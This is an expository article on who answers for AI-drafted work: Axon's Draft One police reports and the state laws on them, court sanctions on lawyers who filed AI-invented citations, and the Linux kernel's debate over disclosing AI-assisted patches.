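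Planted errors and minimum changes are optional, and agencies have not been enthusiastic about them. A white paper by the ACLU (2024) quotes Axon's chief executive as saying that feedback on planted errors was generally "not-great". Marketplace's *Police depts. are quietly disabling AI report safeguards* (2025) discusses an investigation by the journalist Tekendra Parmar, who found that police departments were turning off oversight features and that many did not disclose their use of AI.

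### What researchers have tested

No independent study appears to have tested whether these safeguards help officers catch real mistakes. Existing studies instead examine how quickly officers write and what other people think of the finished reports. Researchers could test the safeguards by giving officers recordings and drafts with known errors, turning on the safeguards for half the officers, and counting the errors left in the signed reports.

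In a randomised trial with a New Hampshire police department, officers with Draft One wrote reports no faster than those without it, according to KQED. The trial took place in 2023 and 2024, so it tested an early version. Ian Adams, who led the trial, cautioned that it covered one agency at one point in time.

Axon commissioned its own blind study, in which 24 outside experts each reviewed ten narratives. Axon (2024) reported that the experts rated the AI-assisted narratives higher for terminology and coherence. Neither quality is evidence that a report is true, and a coherent narrative can make a false statement harder to notice.

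In 2026, Adams and colleagues gave 92 police supervisors 80 police reports from a randomised trial, 20 of which officers had written using Draft One. The supervisors had spent an average of almost 22 years approving police reports, but they did no better than chance at identifying which ones involved AI. They rated AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy, a drop equivalent to moving a report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th, but their ratings of overall quality showed no difference.

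The evidence of lower accuracy is suggestive rather than strong. The p-value for accuracy was 0.038, and accuracy was one of six measures, so one result of this size could easily occur by chance. All six estimates went against the AI-assisted reports. If the measures were independent, the probability that all six would point the same way by chance would be

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 \approx 0.031$$

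But a supervisor who dislikes a report may mark it down on everything, so the measures are probably not independent. The ratings also measure how accurate the reports seemed, not how many factual errors they contained.

Supervisors approved about 22 percent of reports, whether or not AI had helped to write them. They were willing to reject reports, but they didn't reject AI-assisted ones more often, even though they doubted the accuracy of those reports and rated them as less complete. The lower completeness ratings make sense for a tool that works from a transcript. The ACLU took the ratings as a sign that AI writing does not fool experienced police managers, but the equal approval rates are a reason to doubt that these managers would stop a bad draft.

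*From Weapons to Events* (2026), a paper on AI that analyses police footage, similarly criticises the field for judging these tools on acceptance and time saved rather than on whether their output is true to the evidence.

### The drafts that disappeared

In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, investigated Draft One using Axon's manuals and public records from police agencies, and found that it kept neither the AI's first draft nor any edited version. Officers who worked in Axon Evidence, the company's system for storing footage, copied the finished text into their agency's own records system, and the draft disappeared when they closed the window. After that, the only way to tell which words came from the AI and which from the officer was to ask the officer.

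This was deliberate. An Axon product manager had said at a public discussion that the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. EFF concluded that Axon designed the product to avoid scrutiny by judges and defence lawyers.

Agencies also had trouble finding out which reports involved AI. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they couldn't produce a list. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure at the bottom of each report, so it could search for the words "Draft One". It found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. Police in Frederick, Colorado, lost the ability to search this way after they turned off the automatic disclosure, according to EFF's guide to requesting these records. Axon could still identify the reports and sent Frederick a spreadsheet.

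Axon had also told Frederick about a software bug that let officers bypass the review safeguards at least three times. In King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, prosecutors refused to accept any police narrative written with AI, though they hoped such reports would become reliable enough in future.

Axon replied in a statement to Ars Technica, which Belanger (2025) reproduced in *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*. The company said that it had kept an unalterable audit trail of every use of Draft One since the launch, and that officers remained fully responsible for their reports. It also said Draft One followed long-standing police practice, in which agencies keep only the final, approved report and not the edits. Axon added that agencies could now export counts of the drafts each officer had created and submitted.

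Axon's reply answers part of the criticism. EFF's own examples of audit logs confirm that the system recorded requests and signatures, and the new usage reports made it easier to find out who used the tool. But a log of requests can't show who wrote a particular sentence.

The comparison with ordinary reports is less convincing. When an officer writes alone, losing the early versions doesn't hide who wrote the text. With Draft One, software writes some of the words, and losing the early versions can hide which ones. It has never been perfectly clear who wrote a police report, because supervisors can suggest changes that nobody records. But a court can call a supervisor, unlike a language model, to explain those suggestions.

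### What Utah and California require

Two states have passed laws on AI-drafted police reports. The table compares the text of the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (SB 180, 2025) with California's *Penal Code section 13663*, added by SB 524. California's governor signed SB 524 on 10 October 2025, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*.

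| | Utah (SB 180) | California (SB 524) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 7 May 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Disclosure | A disclaimer that the report contains AI-generated content | A set sentence about the use of AI, and the name of every AI program |
| Sign-off | The author certifies that they read and reviewed the report for accuracy | The officer signs to verify that they reviewed it and that its facts are true and correct |
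| First AI draft | No requirement | The agency keeps it for as long as the report |
| Audit trail | No requirement | The agency records who used AI and which footage they used, for as long as it keeps the report |

California's requirements are stricter than Draft One's default settings. The state requires an officer to verify that the facts are true, but Axon's default statement covers only the officer's recollection and omits the sentence about AI that California requires. An agency there would probably need to write its own verification statement and AI disclosure. It would also have to check that the disclosure is still there, because officers can delete Axon's automatic one before they submit a report.

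Utah's law covers more kinds of AI than California's. It applies to any police record created partly with generative AI, while California's definition describes systems that draft reports from camera footage or rework an officer's dictation. California's law might not cover an officer who typed notes into a general chatbot and pasted the answer into a report.

Neither law sets a standard for checking a draft. An officer could skim the text, sign it and meet the formal requirements, unless someone later proved the signed statement false. Utah requires agencies to warn employees that breaking the policy may lead to discipline, while California's section contains no penalty.

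California also dropped a requirement that agencies keep every draft, which was in the bill as introduced, according to the California Legislature's summary. LCW's *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI Assisted Police Reports* still says the law requires this, but the statute only requires agencies to keep the first draft. Comparing that draft with the signed report shows what changed, but not when or in how many steps.

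In 2026, the sponsor of Utah's SB 180 proposed a second law to address the disabled safeguards. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have made agencies publish which safeguards they require, which they don't use and which they let employees bypass. The Senate passed the bill 28 to 0, but FastDemocracy shows no House vote on it, and the House returned it in March.

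### What Axon records now

When California's governor signed SB 524, EFF pointed out that unless Axon changed Draft One, police would have to save the drafts themselves or stop using the product. Axon scheduled a retention feature for December 2025, and its guide links the feature to new legislation. The feature is available only in the United States and is off by default, so a California agency that relies on it to comply has to turn it on.

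According to the May 2026 guide, Axon's systems keep some parts of the process but not others:

| Part of the process | What Axon stores |
|---|---|
| Request for a draft | The officer's name, the recordings, the incident type, the charge level and whether there was an arrest |
| Details the officer typed or spoke before the draft | Whether the officer added any, but not what they were |
| First AI draft | The full text, if the agency has turned on retention |
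| Planted errors and automatic disclosures | Not included in the retained draft |
| Edits between the first draft and the final report | No intermediate versions |
| Sign-off | The officer's name and the full statement they signed |
| Changes to the agency's settings | Which settings changed |

The missing details matter because Draft One rewrites them and blends them into the narrative. EFF expected a retained first draft to show judges and lawyers which parts the officer wrote and which the computer wrote, but it does this only for later edits. A sentence in the first draft itself could have come from the recording, the software or the officer's unrecorded notes. In Axon's own reporting system, the draft can also include information the officer has already entered elsewhere in the report.

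Storing the notes would fix most of this problem. Officers might then write them more cautiously, knowing that a defence lawyer could read them, but that caution is reasonable to expect when the notes can become part of an official account of a crime.

It is also unclear which draft counts as the first when there are several. After seeing a preview, an officer can ask for a shorter or longer version, add details, or discard the draft and try again. Axon doesn't explain whether it keeps every version or only the one the officer inserts. If it keeps only the inserted version, an officer could generate drafts until one suited them, and the text of the others would be lost. California's law refers to the initial narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence", which doesn't settle how to treat a draft that contains the officer's own notes.

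Agencies can also delete a draft too early by accident. One setting deletes drafts when the recordings they are based on reach the end of their retention period. Axon warns agencies not to use it if they keep reports longer than footage, because they would lose drafts that California requires them to keep. In Axon's reporting system, redacting a narrative to seal part of a record also deletes the whole draft, so Axon advises agencies to download a copy first if they want to keep the draft.

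### "The AI wrote that"

Suppose a police report says that a man "stepped towards me with his fist raised". At trial, the defence lawyer plays a video in which the man's hands stay by his sides. Under cross-examination, the officer says that the AI wrote the sentence and that they failed to correct it. EFF reports that many public defenders worry about this kind of answer, because carelessness is much less serious than lying.

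Without the first draft, the lawyer can't easily disprove the officer's explanation. With the draft, the transcript and the audit log, the lawyer can often test it:

| Is the sentence in the first draft? | What the other records show | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|
| No | The officer edited and signed the report | The officer added the sentence, so the explanation is false |
| Yes | Someone says on the recording that the man raised his fist | The AI repeated a spoken claim, which may have been the officer's |
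| Yes | Nobody says this, and the officer added no details | The AI invented it, and the officer missed the error |
| Yes | Nobody says this, but the officer did add details | Either the AI or the officer could be the source |

In the last case, Axon's records can't resolve the question because the log shows that the officer added details but not what they were. A retained draft can also protect an honest officer by confirming that an invented sentence came from the software. The officer would still have to explain why they signed a statement saying they had reviewed the report in detail.

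Deletions can matter too. If the man asked twice to leave and the officer deleted this from the draft, the recording would still contain his requests. The original draft would add evidence that the officer had probably seen them in writing before leaving them out. California's law says that a draft is not an officer's statement, so the lawyer probably couldn't present the deleted sentence as something the officer had claimed. This is fair, since officers are supposed to delete sentences that are wrong. But the law doesn't forbid the lawyer from asking why the officer deleted it.

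A lawyer may still lack the information to challenge the AI itself. According to *From Weapons to Events*, contesting an AI-generated claim requires knowing that AI produced it, which stretch of footage it cites, which version of the model produced it, what the output log contains and how often the system errs under similar conditions. California's law requires agencies to disclose the use of AI, keep the draft and identify the recordings, but it doesn't require a model version, a link from each sentence to a moment in the recording, or error rates. A lawyer might therefore prove one sentence wrong but be unable to show whether such mistakes are common.

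First drafts could also help reveal patterns across many reports. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, warns that companies selling other police technology have an interest in how reports describe it. Axon makes Tasers, for example, so it could benefit if drafts played down problems with them. Stanley doesn't claim that Axon has done this. Researchers with access to hundreds of first drafts and recordings could check how the drafts describe Taser use. With only the final reports, they couldn't separate the software's wording from the officers' edits.

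## Lawyers who file AI-drafted documents with invented citations

Lawyers have filed hundreds of documents citing cases that AI tools invented, even though anyone with a legal database can check whether a case exists. Courts hold the lawyers who signed these documents responsible, including some who never read them.

### What a signature certifies

In US federal civil cases, Rule 11 requires at least one lawyer to sign every written motion or similar filing, according to the text on Counsel Stack. A lawyer who presents the document to the court certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, they believe its legal arguments rest on existing law or make a serious case for changing it.

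This certification doesn't depend on who wrote the document. A lawyer may file a trainee's work, or a program's, after making reasonable checks, so "the AI wrote it" is no defence. It can make matters worse, because a lawyer who uses it to explain an invented case admits that they didn't look the case up.

Lawyers can break Rule 11 even if they honestly believe their filings are accurate. The Northern District of Alabama explained in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) that the rule sets an objective standard, so a violation doesn't require bad faith. The court quoted the US Supreme Court's description of the signer's duty as a "personal, nondelegable responsibility".

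The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. These duties include competence, confidentiality, honesty towards the court and supervision of others, according to National Law Review's *American Bar Association Issues Formal Opinion on Use of Generative AI Tools* (2024). Vaquill AI, a legal data company, quotes passages in which the opinion makes the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task, and tells lawyers who manage others to set clear policies on AI.

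In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, took the same approach. According to the court staff's summary, lawyers break the rules "at the point of signing and filing". The court did not punish lawyers for using AI, because its rules do not directly regulate how they produce a filing.

The problem first became widely known through *Mata v. Avianca* in June 2023. Two New York lawyers had used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six cases that didn't exist. When the court questioned the cases, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. According to Charlotin's database of such decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge falsely named as the author of an invented opinion.

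### Three rulings

In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (District of Kansas, 2026), lawyers signed a colleague's draft, some of them without reading it. *Johnson v. Dunn* involves Butler Snow, a large firm with a written AI policy. *LNU v. Blanche* involves a small immigration firm that had banned AI.

| | *Lexos* | *Johnson* | *LNU* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafted | Mainly one lawyer, using AI | One lawyer, then a partner who added citations from ChatGPT | Law graduates not yet licensed as lawyers, probably using AI |
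| Who signed | The drafter and four colleagues | The first drafter, who also put the partner's and practice leader's names on both motions | One lawyer |
| What they checked | One colleague read the briefs but not the cited cases, and two read nothing | The signer proofread the additions, and the practice leader skimmed one of two motions | The signer reviewed the briefs, but no licensed lawyer read the cited cases |
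| Who was penalised | Four lawyers, fined $12,000 in total | Three lawyers, reprimanded, removed from the case and referred to licensing bodies | The signer and the lawyer who argued the case, each fined $2,500 and suspended for six months |

In *Lexos*, a patent case, Sandeep Seth used AI to help research and draft a brief and did not check the authorities it produced. He copied some of the errors into a second brief. One invented case, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, had the case number of a social security appeal that the judge had handled. The opposing lawyers found the errors and listed them in their reply.

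Seth told the court that two close relatives had been in hospital at the time, and both died soon afterwards. A second signer could have helped in this situation, but nobody asked for more time. The lead lawyer, Christopher Joe, never looked at either brief. David Cooper, the local lawyer in Kansas, received both on the day they were due and relied on the drafters for the citations. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* reports that Cooper had already found a citation error in an earlier brief in the case. The judge saw "simply no oversight" by the experienced lawyers who had signed.

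All five signers broke Rule 11, but the judge varied the penalties according to their roles. The fines ranged from $1,000 to $5,000 (Reuters, *Kansas judge fines attorneys over AI-generated court brief*, 2026) and totaled $12,000 (Mealey's, *Judge Hits Lawyers With $12,000 In Sanctions For AI Errors*, 2026). Michael Doell, who had drafted parts of one brief, was not fined. A Delaware court was more lenient with a local lawyer. Three lawyers in that case broke professional rules, but the judge did not fine the local lawyer, who had received the filing at the last minute and still took responsibility for it (Law360, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

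### A written policy and an outright ban

In June 2023, the law firm Butler Snow warned all its lawyers about invented AI output. Its policy required them to get written permission from a practice leader before using AI for research, and to check the results fully. In May 2025, Matthew Reeves, a partner, ignored the policy and added ChatGPT's citations to two motions that William Cranford had drafted. The motions contained five false citations.

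Each lawyer had a reason to think someone else had checked the work. Cranford did not usually check citations that came from his supervisors, so he looked only for typing and grammar mistakes before he signed. William Lunsford, the practice leader, did not read the first motion. He replied to the email containing the second within about fifteen minutes, partly because Reeves had already reviewed it. Someone more senior would normally have corrected a junior lawyer's work, but nobody was expected to correct Reeves.

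The firm pointed out that real cases supported the same legal points. The judge called this "a stroke of pure luck" and refused to reduce the penalty. She ordered the three lawyers to give her ruling to every client, opposing lawyer and judge in their pending cases. She released two other lawyers whose names were on the motions because they had taken no part in either.

She also released the firm, finding that it had acted reasonably to prevent the misconduct. Under Rule 11, a firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations. But the rule doesn't cover motions about exchanging evidence before trial, like the ones in this case, so the judge had to use the court's inherent power and look for something equivalent to bad faith. The firm might have had more trouble avoiding sanctions if the same citations had appeared in another kind of motion.

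The immigration firm in *LNU* had a stricter rule, which prohibited AI and told its unlicensed writers to check their own citations, but its lawyers did not normally recheck them. Mike Singh Sethi signed an opening brief with two invented cases and two false quotations. William Rounds, who was to argue the case, found the invented cases while preparing for the hearing. The government's lawyers had not pointed them out.

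Sethi then told the court that the invented cases were typing errors and substituted real cases with similar names, which did not support his arguments either. At the hearing, Rounds repeatedly denied that anyone had used AI before conceding that it was possible. According to the court's staff summary, the penalty was severe because of this lack of honesty, and an early admission and apology might have led to a lighter one. The clients won their petition despite the brief.

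Even large firms with a second layer of review can miss such errors. In April 2026 the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a bankruptcy judge for a motion containing material invented by AI. Mukunda (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype*, reports that the firm's lawyers had not followed its AI policy and that a second review had also failed to catch the errors.

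### When managers or the whole firm answer

In England, *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) put more emphasis on the people who run firms. The High Court dealt with two matters together. In one, a barrister's document cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor relied on his client's legal research, and 18 of the 45 cited cases were invented. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators.

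It also said that guidance alone was not enough. Managing partners and heads of chambers (the groups in which barristers work) had to take practical and effective measures, and future hearings would examine whether they had done so. Butler Snow's email and policy would count for less under that test, because they did nothing to stop an unchecked citation from reaching the court. The firm did not promise a procedure for confirming every citation before filing until after the false citations came to light.

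Invented citations also appear in documents with no signing lawyer to hold responsible. The Australian government paid Deloitte Australia about A$440,000 for a 2025 report on an automated system that penalises people who miss their welfare obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited publications that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department that commissioned the report said the recommendations had not changed.

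Here the firm answered for the report through its contract with the client. That seems fair, since a firm decides how many people work on a report and how long they have to check it. But a partial refund is a small cost for a company that large, and it gives no individual employee a reason to open the sources. Having to sign personally provides that reason, but the signer may have received the document an hour before the deadline. Courts could address both problems by penalising the signer and asking managers for evidence that someone had time to check. Blame is divided in the same way when doctors sign AI-drafted notes under schedules set by a hospital.

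### Have heavier penalties reduced the number of cases?

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, maintains the most widely cited count. According to Vaquill AI, his database listed 2,184 decisions worldwide on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. Of the US decisions, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

Charlotin's database includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. Some entries record only a warning, not a penalty. The database doesn't include every invented citation, and it can't include errors that nobody noticed. If Rounds had not spotted the invented cases in *LNU*, that brief might never have been counted. Charlotin told MPR News (2025) that he suspected there were "many, many, many more".

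In June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found 889 US decisions with a warning label on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw, the two main legal databases. Charlotin listed 1,058 at the time. These counts don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) suggests that the known cases are probably a tiny share of all US litigation.

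Penalties have become heavier in some courts. The judge in *Johnson* argued that if fines and embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite". Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that in June 2026 a Mississippi judge removed all four lawyers from a case in which both sides had filed invented citations, and barred two of them from the district for two years. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that in November Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had been dishonest about four invented cases and had committed other violations.

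Cases have not fallen since. Vaquill AI counted 207 US entries involving lawyers in 2025, or about 17 a month, and 361 in 2026 up to October, or about 39 a month. But the increase may have slowed, as the database grew by roughly five entries a day both from late April to mid-May 2026 and from mid-May to October.

This isn't good evidence that severe penalties fail to deter lawyers, because more lawyers are using AI, and opponents and judges now know to look for invented cases. Decisions also come long after the filings. Seth and his colleagues filed their briefs 16 days before the ruling in *Johnson*, but their case was counted in the 2026 figures.

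The severe penalties are also exceptions. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, gives these US figures from the database:

| | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 524 | 668 |
| With a financial penalty | 97 (18.5%) | 58 (8.7%) |
| With a disciplinary referral | 59 (11.3%) | 21 (3.1%) |

The share of cases with either consequence fell by more than half, although Langham describes a crackdown. People representing themselves made up about 60 percent of cases in both years, so a change in who was caught can't explain the drop. Some 2026 cases may still lead to penalties. Even so, a lawyer who files an invented citation may or may not be caught and punished, and the typical fine is small. Vaquill AI puts the median payment in cases involving US lawyers at $3,000, including awards of legal costs.

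EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?* questions whether the penalties in *Johnson* went too far and argues that a calibrated approach can still deter. A higher chance of detection might deter lawyers more than a harsher penalty for the few who are caught. Software can make detection more likely before the document reaches a judge.

### What drafting software could show

Checking a citation means confirming that the case exists under that name and number, contains the quotation, and supports the lawyer's point. Software can check the first two by searching a legal database, but someone usually has to read the case to check the third.

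Comparing names and numbers would have flagged at least four of the five false citations in *Johnson*. One of the numbers led to a personal injury case about a ship. Searching for the quoted words would have exposed most of the inventions in *Lexos*, but not all of the brief's errors. Seth also cited a real decision, *Liquid Dynamics*, to argue that an expert could testify despite misreading a patent's terms, but the appeals court in that case had upheld the exclusion of such an opinion.

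The Ninth Circuit calls this kind of error an inaccuracy and warns that it may be more dangerous in the long run than a fabrication, because lawyers and judges are less likely to notice it. A link to the case can make the error more convincing, since the reader sees that the case is real.

Links in legal databases can also be wrong. After the ruling in *Mata*, Westlaw and Lexis briefly displayed the text of one of the invented opinions, with links to other invented cases. UNC Law Library reports that both have since occasionally linked a false citation to a real case that shares its number. Lexis is now introducing a system to prevent this.

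Some evidence suggests that access to real sources reduces errors without eliminating them. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested research tools that retrieve legal documents before answering. They found hallucinations in 17 to 33 percent of answers, fewer than the general-purpose model GPT-4 produced. Because the tests were run in 2024, the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The study also didn't measure how many errors lawyers failed to catch.

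Specialised legal tools also appear in court decisions. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. According to Vaquill AI, 117 US entries involving lawyers name a tool. About 57 of these name ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. We can't tell which kind is safer without knowing how many lawyers use each. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) reports that most of the sellers Charlotin examined had made exaggerated claims about hallucinations and later backed away from them, at least implicitly.

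A link also doesn't make anyone read the source. When Magentic-UI's answers came with links to supporting screenshots, people still failed to identify about half of the wrong answers. Software could therefore mark every citation that nobody has opened. The mark would need to be specific, as *Johnson* shows. Reeves's additions to one motion appeared as tracked changes, so Cranford could see exactly what was new, but he still only proofread it. A label such as "from ChatGPT, case not opened" would have given him information that the tracked changes did not.

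The software could also record who confirmed each point:

| Check | Who or what could do it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| The case exists | Software | The database searched and the date |
| The quotation is accurate | Software | The matching passage |
| The case supports the argument | A lawyer | The lawyer's name and the passage they relied on |

Asking for the passage matters because a lawyer could tick a box without opening the case. They could still choose a passage carelessly, but another lawyer could review that choice in a minute or two. In *Johnson*, such a record would have had no name beside Reeves's citations, so Cranford and Lunsford could not have assumed that someone had checked them.

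Checking the citations in an ordinary motion need not take long. After the false citations came to light, an outside firm used 28 lawyers to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 Butler Snow filings, an average of about seven per filing, and found no more invented ones. A long brief takes more time to check, but it also has more citations that could be false.

### Should lawyers have to disclose that they used AI?

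With a disclosure requirement, judges and opponents would know which filings need closer checking. The requirement might also prompt a lawyer to ask colleagues how they produced a draft. This is useful when opponents miss invented citations, as the government's lawyers did in *LNU*.

But signers can disclose only the AI use they know about. Neither Cranford nor Lunsford knew that Reeves had used ChatGPT, and Sethi believed that his firm's ban was working. All three could have honestly stated that they knew of no AI use. As AI becomes part of ordinary research software, most filings may carry the same disclosure and so do little to help judges decide which ones to check.

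The view that existing duties suffice has support from the courts. According to Vaquill AI, the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, considered requiring all lawyers to certify their use of AI and decided against it. A special rule for AI can seem unnecessary because a lawyer who invents a case without AI breaks the same rules as one who copies an invented case from a chatbot.

Existing duties cover the misconduct, but some lawyers still sign without checking. Richmond (2025) observes in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that lawyers often sign court documents without considering what the signature means. A second general statement could easily become as automatic as the signature, or as the certification that police officers type under an AI-drafted report.

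In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court adopted a more specific requirement, amending the state's rules so that filings must include verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate. This applies whether an error came from AI, a trainee or an old brief. The signer can also check these things, unlike a colleague's undisclosed use of a chatbot.

Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes Shay Elbaum's proposal to make people attach copies of any unpublished cases they cite. Someone would then at least have to find each case. But the lawyers in *Mata* submitted copies of invented cases, so the copies would have to come from a court or a legal database.

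Disclosure makes more sense for lawyers who have already filed invented citations. In *LNU*, the Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement on the firm. Its lawyers must state under penalty of perjury whether they used AI and which tool, and the signer must confirm that every citation and quotation refers to a real authority (adversecounsel, 2026, *Ninth Circuit draws the line on AI briefs*). The court also expects any lawyer who discovers an error to report it immediately and explain where it came from. A firm that records the source of each citation could do this within hours, whereas Sethi and Rounds could only say that AI had "more likely than not" produced their errors.

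## The Linux kernel and Amazon: who signs off AI-written code

A court may not learn who wrote which part of a brief until something goes wrong. Software projects routinely record who contributed what, because code can pass through several people before anyone uses it. In 2026 the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, began requiring a line about AI in these records, then dropped the requirement within months. Amazon reportedly chose to require approval from a more senior engineer instead, but it denies having such a rule.

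### How a change gets into the kernel

A programmer who wants to change shared code submits a *patch*. Reviewers see it as a *diff*, a list of differences that marks each line to remove with a minus sign and each line to add with a plus sign. If they accept the patch, it becomes a *commit* in the project's permanent history, which names the author and shows which lines changed. A later commit can reverse a faulty one, but it can't repair harm already done on computers that ran the faulty code.

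Kernel contributors email their patches to maintainers, who each look after part of the code. A patch may pass through several layers of maintainers before it reaches Linus Torvalds, Linux's creator. According to *Signed-off-by* in the Linux kernel documentation, the project introduced the sign-off line to track who did what along the way.

Whoever adds a "Signed-off-by" line to a patch certifies the Developer's Certificate of Origin. Under its first clause, reproduced in the Linux kernel documentation's *Sign your work*, the signer states that they created the contribution at least in part and have the right to submit it under the stated open-source licence. The certificate concerns where the code came from, not whether it works, so someone can truthfully sign a patch that contains a serious bug.

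The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding a Signed-off-by line, because only a human can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person submitting the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it meets the licensing requirements, and take full responsibility for it. The document sets no penalty for failing to do so.

These rules came out of a 2025 meeting of maintainers. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the maintainers agreed that a human must always be accountable, that purely machine-generated patches were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. Sasha Levin, who had pushed for the agreement, promised to write it down but not to enforce it.

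The rules created a separate Assisted-by line for disclosure. It named the AI tool and model version, and could also list specialised code-analysis programs. In March 2026 Jonathan Corbet, in *[PATCH] docs: add an Assisted-by mention* (2026), proposed adding the requirement to the kernel's main contributor guide, with a warning that failure to disclose "may impede the acceptance of your work".

### What an investigator could learn from one entry

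That same month, two developers at the chip company AMD submitted a patch to the script that checks other patches for mistakes. It would teach the script to check the new line. Wentland and Hung's *[PATCH v2] scripts/checkpatch* (2026) had itself been written with AI assistance, and its entry, without the email addresses, included these lines:

```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-opus-4.6
Co-developed-by: Alex Hung
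Signed-off-by: Alex Hung
Signed-off-by: Harry Wentland
```

Suppose the script started rejecting valid patches two years later, and someone wanted to know why:

| Question | What the entry and the diff show |
|---|---|
| Who vouched for the change? | Hung and Wentland |
| Was AI involved? | Yes, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| What changed? | 11 added lines and one removed |
| Which of those lines did Claude write? | Not recorded |
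| Which developer used it, and what did they ask for? | Not recorded |
| How carefully did they check the result? | Not recorded |

The entry also doesn't show whether anyone approved Claude's actions as it worked. The project doesn't keep the AI's first version either, although California requires this for police reports. Developers had anticipated some of these gaps. In 2025, Gilbert, in *[RFC PATCH] docs: submitting-patches*, supported disclosing automatically generated code, and another developer replied that naming a tool reveals nothing about the prompt or context.

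Still, the investigator would know whom to ask, which is the most valuable part of the entry. Hung and Wentland could explain what they meant the code to do, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### Why the maintainers dropped the AI line

In July 2026 kernel developer Jeff Layton argued in *Remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026) that many contributors ignored the rule and that it gave AI companies free advertising. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, wanted to keep it. He didn't care which model was named, but he wanted a "signal" that someone had used AI so that he could review the patch accordingly. In his reply to Layton (2026), he said the attribution line was already useful for many patches in his parts of the kernel.

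The advertising problem was easy to solve. Christian Brauner, another maintainer, proposed replacing the product name with "LLM", for large language model. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated the change, which includes this pair of lines:

```
-  Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
+  Assisted-by: LLM coccinelle sparse
```

Coccinelle and sparse are programs that analyse code. By September the Linux kernel documentation used the shorter form. As a result, if a model turned out to make a particular mistake, investigators could no longer search the history for its other patches. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested that the line could instead record how the developer had used the AI, for example for design, writing code or tests. That would have filled one of the gaps in the table, but he didn't ask for it to be part of this change.

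Brauner also questioned whether the information belonged in the permanent history. He argued in the *Simplify attribution* thread (2026) that it mainly helps a reviewer decide how closely to look, so it has no use once the review is over. In the same thread (2026), David Hildenbrand preferred to put it in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches, and thought disclosure was impossible to enforce. According to Corbet, at least one maintainer was already deleting the lines before accepting patches.

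The figures support the complaint that many people ignored the rule. According to another message in that thread (2026), 706 commits in the first test version of Linux 7.2 included the line, about 5 percent of the total. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that the share rose to about 10 percent of the 18,533 commits for Linux 7.3, although developers believed AI use was much more common. The increase could reflect more AI use, better compliance, or both.

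Because so many AI-assisted commits lacked the line, its absence was only weak evidence that a commit did not involve AI. Suppose half of all commits involved AI and a tenth of all commits, all of them AI-assisted, carried the line. Then 40 of every 90 commits without it, or 44 percent, would also involve AI. An investigator who found no line would lower their estimate of the chance that AI was involved only from 50 percent to 44. When Torvalds joked in September that AI was to blame for an unusually large test version, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* that the kernel had a tag that could settle the question. But counting the tags could have given only a minimum for the number of AI-assisted commits.

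In October the maintainers agreed to drop the requirement, and Kroah-Hartman now supported this. Laurent Pinchart objected that the project needed clear expectations about AI even if some people ignored them. Torvalds answered that the kernel wouldn't make "stupid rules" against using particular tools, and that what mattered was whether developers understood their code. According to Brown (2027) in *Zack's Kernel News*, he had taken a similar position in November 2025, calling AI "just another tool". Torvalds's argument is a good one against banning AI, but it doesn't address a disclosure requirement, which would let people use whatever tool they like.

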